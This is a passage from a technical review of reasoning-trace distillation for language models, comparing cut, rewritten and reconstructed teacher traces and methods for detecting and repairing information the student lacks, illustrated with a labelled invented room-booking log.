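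Google doesn't return Gemini's raw chain of thought, so even the full text in this study includes only Gemini's visible reasoning. For their main experiment, Lù and Reddy limited how much Gemini could think. When they gave it a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning didn't get longer, and the student trained on it solved only 24.4% of the tasks. They suggest that Gemini did more of its reasoning in its hidden chain of thought, which left a weaker signal in the visible text.

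Something in the data actively harmed the student, rather than just giving it a weaker signal. The student scored nine points below the one trained on no reasoning, which scored 33.6%, and below its own score before training. If the text had merely become uninformative, the two students should have scored about the same. Perhaps the teacher's actions depended on hidden deliberation and no longer followed from its visible remarks, as with the cut traces.

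But the actions changed too, because the larger-budget teacher made its own attempts at the practice tasks. Gemini solved about 72% of them with the larger budget and 77% with the reduced one. This left slightly less training data, which hardly matters, since the student still reached 40.2% when Lù and Reddy discarded more than a third of the original attempts. The quality of the actions may matter more. Training a student on the larger-budget attempts with the reasoning removed would help to settle this. A score near 33.6% would indicate that the reasoning text was the problem, while one near 24% would point to the actions.

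### Rewriting instead of cutting

Rewriting a trace can shorten it by removing repetition while keeping the conclusion, which is usually lost when the end is cut off. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, rewrote them. The rewrites kept the same final answers and averaged between 8.6% and 21.0% of the original length, depending on the teacher and the rewriter.

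For the Qwen teacher, Griot and colleagues also cut each raw trace to the length of Ministral's rewrite, so that students would get the same number of tokens per example. The table shows percent accuracy for three students trained with LoRA.

| Student | Test questions | Raw trace | Ministral's rewrite | Cut to the same length | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | All | 52.8 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
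| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Mathematics | 59.6 | 49.1 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 65.7 | 62.1 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 45.8 | 54.6 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | All | 86.2 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Mathematics | 94.3 | 88.9 | 61.2 | 31.9 |

Raw traces gave every student its highest overall accuracy with either teacher. The Llama student, like the web agent, did worse with cut traces than with answers alone, but the two Qwen students did better.

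Cutting traces can remove more than the overall scores show. For Qwen3.5-9B, cutting looks as good as rewriting overall, but in mathematics the student scored 28 points lower with the cut traces. Most of the other questions are multiple choice, so a student can often pick the right answer without finishing a derivation.

Training loss did not predict which students would be better at mathematics. In all seven configurations that Griot and colleagues tested, students trained on cut traces ended with lower loss than those trained on Ministral's rewrites, but performed worse.

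The comparison of cutting with rewriting is well controlled, since the questions, answers and amount of training text all match. The comparison of raw traces with rewrites matches only the questions and answers. The raw traces gave Qwen3.5-9B 635 million tokens of training text, and it then wrote about 1,800 tokens per test question. Ministral's rewrites gave it 74 million tokens, and it then wrote about 170 per question. Part of the raw traces' lead may therefore come from more training text and more computation at test time, and not only from what the rewriters left out.

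Long traces can also hurt a student's performance. The Llama student did better at mathematics after training on rewrites than after training on raw traces. Griot and colleagues attribute this to the student's length limit of 8,192 tokens, which it reached on 15.4% of all test questions after training on raw traces.

Griot and colleagues also checked whether the rewriters had introduced errors. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, compared the rewrites with the Qwen teacher's traces and classed about 98% as faithful. The researchers conclude that false statements explain little of the lost accuracy. But their instructions let the rewriters omit false starts and redundant exploration, and earlier experiments suggest that students need some of that material. On GSM8K, the judge classed over 99% of the rewrites as faithful but found that only about 86% supported the correct answer when read on their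 own.

Rewriting lowered scores the most in medicine, where the larger students lost between 4.7 and 8.5 points with full fine-tuning. Griot and colleagues attribute this to the density of facts such as drug names and doses, which a student may not have learned already.

Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.0% after full fine-tuning on answers alone, but nearly all its outputs ran to the length limit. The problem was mainly a failure to stop, so the score is weak evidence about the value of the missing reasoning.

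### Worked answers make better targets than summaries

In this experiment, the Llama student trained on "answer only" data wrote about two tokens per question. Reasoning models usually write more than that after the chain of thought, giving the user a solution that often includes the main steps.

In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on this text for competition mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as teachers. The text gave the best balance between accuracy and length of the shortened targets they tried, and it beat generic summaries with the same number of tokens. This is probably because a worked solution carries out the steps, while a summary may only mention them.

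Heddaya and colleagues also tried to make the student reason less. When they stopped its reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, the student wrote a longer solution, which undid some of the saving. They then shortened the teacher's traces gradually during training, so that the student would learn to do the missing steps internally. This method had worked on simple tasks but helped little here. The traces were long and varied, and a network can do only a limited amount of serial computation between two written tokens.

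Commercial models that hide their reasoning still return worked answers, and a developer who adds reasoning summaries to those answers may make the training data worse. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini. The Qwen model scored 71.2% on MATH500 before this training, 68.4% after training on the answers alone, and 19.8% after training on the summaries and answers together.

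Missing steps alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop. The student's score on a programming test also fell, from 28.9% to almost zero, with either kind of training, which suggests that it had stopped giving answers in a format that could be marked. When DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher and the summaries were of similar length and style, adding them raised the MATH500 score from 61.0% to 63.0%.

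### Do students need correct or readable traces?

Training on accurate rewrites can still lower a student's accuracy. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* covers the opposite case, in which the trace is wrong and the answer is right. In one example, a passage lists the jobs of Morus Hasratyan, including one at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and one at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The task is to name his other employer during his time at the university.

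The correct trace contains the relation between the two periods ("during") and the sentence about the museum. The incorrect trace replaces them with a wrong relation and a sentence about some other job. Both versions end with the museum as the answer, so only the trace differs.

Training on incorrect traces did not consistently make students less accurate. In the example, a Llama student trained on them wrote that the relevant fact was a job at an air force college, then correctly answered with the museum. The passage contains everything the student needs, so it can learn to answer from the passage without relying on the trace. Training without any traces had already raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on these questions from 6.4% to 60.3%. In a long calculation, where each step uses the one before, wrong steps would be much harder to ignore.

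The published version also reports that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. If this is a share of all the problems, it is low partly because students often failed to write a correct trace, and it doesn't show how often a correct trace was followed by a wrong answer.

To test readability, the researchers trained larger students on raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, on GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of those traces, and on the simple correct traces from the first experiment. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind. The students learned best from the raw traces, which people found the hardest to interpret, rating them on average 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental effort.

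The summaries and explanations covered the same questions as the raw traces, all of which R1 had answered correctly. But they differed from the traces in length, style and author. The result is good evidence that a text's readability is a poor guide to how well students learn from it. It doesn't show that students would learn better from a trace if it were harder to read.

### Reasoning written after the fact

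A trace can also be reconstructed, reaching the teacher's answer by invented steps that the teacher may never have taken. Students trained on reconstructed reasoning have outperformed students trained on summaries and answers alone. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one Llama student scored 52.4% on MATH500 when trained on the reconstructed reasoning and 16.4% when trained on the summaries and answers.

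This 36-point gap overstates the benefit of the invented traces, because training on the summaries and answers lowered the student's score by about 26 points from its original 42.1%. Training the student on DeepSeek-R1's own traces and answers raised its score to 59.6%. That comparison changes the teacher and the answers as well as the reasoning, but it suggests that a developer with access to a good open model may gain nothing from invented traces.

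Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*. They kept the questions and visible responses fixed, and students trained on reconstructed traces matched or beat students trained on the teacher's own traces on several benchmarks. The scores come from single runs with one small student model. Shen and colleagues also point out that a more accurate student is not evidence that the reconstruction matches the original reasoning.

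These gains seem to conflict with earlier experiments, in which training on reasoning written with the answer in view did harm. Differences between the student models may partly explain this. Kim and colleagues trained a model that already reasoned at length and had useful checking habits that it could lose. Shen and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, which had much less to lose and could gain more from any orderly derivation.

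### Traces built for one student

If the value of a trace depends on the student, a developer can start from the student's own attempts. *Beyond the Answer* (October 2026) does this for questions that require facts from several passages. The student attempts each question four times, and a second model revises or repairs the most promising attempt.

The method chooses among the versions using a copy of the student with frozen weights. This copy reads the question, the passages and one candidate trace, then predicts the answer. Among the traces that lead it to the right answer, the method picks the one that makes that answer most probable. This is close to measuring the information that one particular student can use. It doesn't establish that the steps are correct, because the copy might have found the answer in the passages. A trace that reveals the answer could also score well.

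The method also changes the weighting of the loss. With a trace of 300 tokens and an answer of three, an ordinary average gives the answer about 1% of the weight. The paper uses

loss = 0.85 × (average over trace and answer) + 0.15 × (average over answer)

which raises the answer's share to about 16%.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B after training on questions from one benchmark, MuSiQue. The other three benchmarks test whether the gains carry over.

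| Training text | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| The student's own correct attempts | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Best rival rewriting method | 57.9 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| Traces built for the student | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

On MuSiQue, training the student on answers alone worked almost as well as training it on traces built for it, so a developer who tested only there would conclude that answers were nearly enough. On the other benchmarks, the student trained on answers alone did worse than before training, by ten points on QuALITY. Training on the traces built for the student raised its 2Wiki score by almost 21 points compared with answers alone. It also beat the best rival method by about 0.5 points on MuSiQue and 5.3 points on 2Wiki.

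The paper defines the teaching value of a set of traces as a difference between two training runs:

value = score after training with the traces − score after training on the same examples without them

The questions, passages, answers, starting weights, number of updates and number of times each example appears must be the same. The table's scores do not isolate this quantity because they compare whole training recipes. For instance, the row for the student's own attempts covers only questions it answered correctly, and the recipe for the built traces also controls how often the repaired examples appear.

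Lù and Reddy's removal of the reasoning from otherwise identical attempts comes much closer to this definition.

### A useful trace and a true one

A student can learn from a derivation the teacher never went through, and results from Shen and colleagues suggest that it can work as well as the teacher's original reasoning.

The evidence that traces with wrong steps can be useful is much weaker, because students could ignore the incorrect traces about Hasratyan's jobs. No experiment here shows that a student can learn a long calculation from wrong steps.

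A genuine record of a model's reasoning may not be useful for training students either. Students learned less from the web agent's shortened traces than from training data with no reasoning, and Llama improved more at mathematics when trained on rewritten traces than on complete raw ones.

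## How can missing information be detected and the training repaired?

A student model may fail because its training log omits a page that the teacher model read, because the teacher did a calculation without writing it out, or because the teacher used a fact from its own training that the student never learned. Restoring the page helps only in the first case, so a developer should look for the cause before changing the training data.

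### List what the teacher could see

The easiest check is to list everything in the teacher's context at each step and compare it with what the student will have at the same step. The list should cover instructions, files, search results, tool outputs, reference answers and any reasoning kept from earlier turns. If the teacher used a page to make a decision but the page enters the student's record only afterward, the student still has to predict that decision without it.

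The following log is invented. An agent has to book a room for twelve people on Friday, and writes:

> The Ash room and the Birch room both seat twelve. I'll book Birch.

Before writing this, the teacher had opened the building's notices page, which listed the Ash room as closed for repairs. The log export kept the agent's text but omitted the page.

The list reveals the omission, but it can't show that the page affected the choice, because the teacher might have chosen Birch without it. It also misses any instructions that a provider adds without telling its customers, and any information the teacher used from pretraining.

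### Score the same words twice

A language model can assign probabilities to text that already exists. The developer can therefore score the log twice with the same model, once with the page in its context and once without, and compare the results for each token:

log ratio = log₂ P(token | task, page, earlier tokens) − log₂ P(token | task, earlier tokens)

| Token | Probability with the page | Probability without it | Log ratio (bits) |
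|---|---|---|---|
| "both" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "I'll" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| "Birch" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

"Birch" depends most on the page, with a log ratio of log₂(0.95/0.50) ≈ 0.93 bits. "I'll" also depends on it. Without the page, the model has a 40% chance of writing something else there, such as "Let me check the notices", which is what a student that hasn't seen the notices should write.

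Yang and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this ratio also measures how much a token reveals about the hidden input. If the two rooms are equally likely to be closed, the word "Birch" raises the probability that Ash is closed from 0.50 to 0.95, a factor of 1.9.

The 0.93 bits describe one word in one log. The information gap is an average over all the pages the teacher might have read and all the words it might have written. Suppose one of the two rooms is always closed, each equally often, and the teacher picks the open one 95% of the time. The gap is then

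0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.50) ≈ 0.71 bits

If only one page in ten reports a closure and the teacher otherwise picks at random, the gap is about 0.07 bits, although this log still gives 0.93.

The average is also wrong if the student produces the words. A student without the page picks each room half the time, and the log ratios of its choices average −1.20 bits. The model's guess without the page may also differ from the teacher's average behaviour. If the model habitually chooses Birch 70% of the time without the page, the average over the teacher's words is 0.84 bits, of which 0.13 reflect that habit.

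Peng and colleagues instead compare the model's uncertainty at each token, which can miss a reversal. If the model gives Ash a 95% probability without the page and Birch a 95% probability with it, its uncertainty is the same in both cases, but the log ratio for "Birch" is 4.25 bits.

Any long addition to a prompt can shift probabilities, so the developer should also score the log with an unrelated page in the prompt. As a similar control, Tian and colleagues gave the model the teacher's prompt format without a hint, and they found that real hints shifted its predictions much more. However, their training results showed that a hint that causes a larger shift is not necessarily better.

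Scoring requires token probabilities, which commercial models often don't provide, and it tests only the inputs the developer suspects. It also can't detect latent knowledge, because the same weights produce both scores.

### Train matched students

To see how much the gap matters, the developer has to train copies of the same student, one on the full traces, one on reduced traces and one on the answers alone, with everything else the same. For the room-booking agent, the reduced traces might leave out the sentence where the agent chooses the room but keep the booking itself.

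The hidden fact must vary in the test. Each request should appear twice, once with Ash closed and once with Birch closed. A student that can't find out which room is closed gets the same input both times, so it can't average more than 50%. If Ash were closed in every test, a student that always booked Birch would score 100%.

Training and testing another copy of the student with the page in its context helps identify the cause. If only this copy succeeds, the others failed because they lacked the page. If it fails too, the student probably lacks a skill or some other knowledge. Swapping traces after training, as Sullivan and Koller did, instead tests whether a trained model uses the trace it writes.

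Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) made a similar comparison in *GATES* with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model acted as teacher when it was given a mathematical document and answered a question generated from it, and as student when it was given only the question. They trained copies of the model on 551 questions and tested them on 50 new ones and on four public mathematics benchmarks.

| Training text | New questions (%) | Benchmark average (%) |
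|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 20.2 |
| Answers alone | 10–12 | 16.2–17.1 |
| All the teacher's traces | 54 | 32.3 |
| Filtered traces | 62 | 35.4 |

The ranges cover two versions of answer-only training, with and without the document in the prompt. Both taught the model to answer without reasoning first, which probably explains the low scores better than the missing document does. On the new questions, filtered traces beat unfiltered ones by four questions out of 50. Each question came with only one document, so the experiment doesn't show how a student behaves when the hidden fact changes.

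### Remove the input or share it

A developer can withhold the hidden input from the teacher. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that traces written without the solution did far less harm than traces written with it. However, the teacher fails more often without the solution, and it produces no usable trace for problems it can't solve alone. In a small comparison by Peng and colleagues, students scored 46.7 on ArenaHard when the teacher wrote three unaided attempts and kept the best, and 44.0 when it wrote reasoning backwards from the answer.

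Selecting traces by their outcome can put a private fact back into the training data. Suppose the teacher picks rooms without seeing the notices, and the developer keeps only the bookings that succeeded. Every log in the training set then shows the teacher choosing the open room, just as if it had read the notices.

If the answer depends on a private fact, it's better to give the student the page, or a tool that fetches it. As with the one-bit file, the repaired log should include the command that opens the notices, and the loss should exclude the returned text. In theory this also prevents self-delusion about the page, though Ortega and colleagues did not test it on language models. The developer needs a copy of the page as it was that day, because the notices may have changed since. The student also has to read more text, and it needs access to the same source after deployment.

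### Show the teacher less

In mathematics, a developer may want to keep some of the help that a solution gives. The short hints that Tian and colleagues tested can do this for larger student models. For the 4-billion-parameter student, hints giving a general framing or a problem category beat the full solution by about one point averaged over all checkpoints, with each of three random seeds. A much larger model wrote the hints, and an audit found that 1.4% of the named strategies gave away the answer in other words.

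Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, split the solution at punctuation marks and hide some of the pieces at random, repeating this to produce several versions. The teacher scores the student's attempt once with each version, and training moves the student towards the average of the teacher's predictions. Hiding 30% of the pieces worked best. The extra passes through the network use more memory.

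In the room log example, this method would hide the sentence about repairs 30% of the time. The average probability of "Birch" would fall from 0.95 to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.815, but the student would still learn to name a room it has no reason to prefer.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, show the teacher everything but weaken its influence where its predictions differ most from the student's. The target is the product of the two models' probabilities, each raised to a power that sets its weight. With equal weights, the target for "Birch" would be 0.81. The researchers report gains of up to 4.2% on science questions over GRPO and ordinary self-distillation. However, the method also weakens some useful corrections, because the two models also differ where the student has made a mistake.

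### Filter out dependent traces

Stein and colleagues sampled eight teacher traces for each question and kept the question only if at least four gave the same answer. They then dropped traces that disagreed with the majority or contained words referring to the document. In their view, the agreement test removes reasoning that a student could not follow without the document.

Agreement between copies of a model is better evidence that their answer is right than that it follows from the question. If eight copies of the teacher had read the notices page, nearly all of them would book Birch, so the log would pass a test for agreement. It would also pass a test for mentions of the page, because "I'll book Birch" doesn't mention it.

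A filter based on the log ratio would catch missing information. The developer could discard traces with high ratios or leave the high-ratio tokens out of the loss. But a good solution also makes correct steps more probable, so a strict limit on the ratio would remove some of the most useful steps. Any filter also leaves less training data, and the remaining questions would probably be easier.

### Let rewards set the direction

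Yang and colleagues' method, RLSD, keeps the hidden input but doesn't let it determine what the student should write. The student makes eight attempts at each question, and a checker marks the final answers. As in GRPO, the method compares each attempt's score with the group's average to get a positive or negative value called the advantage. The sign determines whether training makes the tokens in that attempt more or less likely.

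The teacher, which is the same model with the correct answer in its context, affects only the size of each change. If the advantage is positive, each token's weight is its probability with the answer divided by its probability without it. If the advantage is negative, the fraction is inverted. The method limits the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2, then computes

token's advantage = attempt's advantage × (1 − λ + λ × weight)

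Here λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 training steps.

Suppose the booking system accepts Birch and rejects Ash, and the notices page is the hidden input. In a successful attempt, the weight for "Birch" is 1.9, which the limit cuts to 1.2. At the start of training, the formula makes the reinforcement 10% stronger than usual. In a failed attempt, the ratio for "Ash" is 0.05/0.50, or 0.1, which inverts to a weight of 10. The limit also cuts this to 1.2, so the penalty is 10% larger, and the teacher can't turn it into a reward.

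The method raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average score from 51.49 to 56.18 on five benchmarks that combine images and text. GRPO reached 53.86, and adding the GRPO loss to the self-distillation loss gave 52.91. The scores come from step 200, so the hidden answer had no direct influence during the last three-quarters of training. If the gain is real, a small adjustment early in training was enough to produce it.

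The main results cover one base model, but Liu and colleagues also ran the method on text-only mathematics to compare it with their own. The table gives average scores on three competitions.

| Model | Before training | Self-distillation with full solution | Reward sets direction | Masked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.04 | 41.20 | 44.91 | 46.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.20 | 62.68 | 65.28 | 67.69 |
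| Qwen3-8B | 66.02 | 68.98 | 71.20 | 73.24 |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 68.1 |

Both repairs beat ordinary self-distillation on every model. Masking beat the reward-based method by about two questions in ninety, in an experiment run by the inventors of masking.

Training with a reward requires a checkable outcome and several attempts per question, but it can teach behaviour that an informed teacher never shows. If a student sometimes opens the notices page before booking, those attempts will succeed more often, and training will reinforce the habit. The reward cannot help if the student never opens the page.

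### Answer the student's own guesses

Ortega and colleagues propose correcting self-delusion by using different training signals for what the student observes and what it does. For observations, the student predicts what will happen next, and the actual outcome determines the loss. They call this factual teaching.

For actions, the student predicts the teacher's choice, samples its own action from that prediction, and adds the sampled action to its history. The teacher, which knows the hidden fact, then reveals what it would have done, and the loss is −log of the probability the student gave that action. This is counterfactual teaching because the target is an action that nobody took.

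In the two-box example, the student opens box 1 at random and finds the prize half the time, so it learns from the outcomes that its own choice gives no information about where the prize is. The teacher's answers train it to predict, from what it has observed so far, what an informed player would do. With enough training, the student treats its past actions as interventions.

The method requires a teacher that can respond to situations the student has created, which a recording can't do. If the recorded teacher opened box 2 and the student opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Adding recordings in which the teacher opened box 1 wouldn't help, because the teacher opened it knowing that the prize was there.

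Without a teacher to consult, the developer needs the causal structure, including a hypothesis about what the hidden fact was and how it influenced the teacher. The developer can then calculate what would follow from a choice made without knowing that fact. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning this structure from recordings alone as an open problem.

A developer who can still run the teacher with access to the notices page can apply the method to the room log. The student will then stop treating its own choice of Birch as evidence that Ash is closed, but it will still have to open the page to find out whether Ash is closed.

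### Plan before writing backwards

When a developer has answers without reasoning, a model can be used to write the missing reasoning. Telling that model to hide the answer makes its words depend on the answer more. Peng and colleagues instead have the model plan the structure first. The plan is a list of steps, each with one of eight labels, such as "planning", "inference" or "backtrack", and a description that contains no results. The description can be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then turns the plan into full reasoning, and it can see the answer throughout both stages.

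On the scale used for the earlier instructions, dependence at each token fell from 47.5 to 33.3, and the score for giving the answer away fell from 52.3 to 40.8. Because prompted writers sometimes skipped labels or put results in the plan, the researchers also trained a teacher to write in this format. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores.

| Training text | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME 2025 |
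|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain backward-written reasoning | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Plan first, by instruction | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Plan first, from the trained teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Planning first recovered at most about 30% of the AIME loss. Some of that gain may come from students learning to plan rather than from weaker dependence on the answer. In the smaller ArenaHard comparison, students scored 48.2 with the instruction alone, compared with 46.7 for the best of three unaided attempts. The method adds a generation step, and the stronger version also requires training a teacher.

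### Facts in the teacher's weights

Hints, masking, weaker teacher signals, filters and plans all address information in the teacher's context, not its latent knowledge. A larger teacher with no documents would still write that Benedict is in Hubbard County, probably in all eight samples. Of the three checks, only matched students could reveal the problem, by giving wrong answers about towns missing from the training data.

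A document or search tool can supply a missing fact, whether the teacher read that fact or remembered it. Rewards can teach the student to use the tool, as long as a correct answer after a search earns more than a guess. RLSD's token weights don't add to this, because the teacher and student share parameters.

The training signals that Ortega and colleagues propose apply to any information the teacher has and the student lacks. If a larger teacher corrected the student's own guesses about counties, the student could learn not to treat a county it had just written as evidence that the county was right. The student would still have to memorise the right county or look it up.
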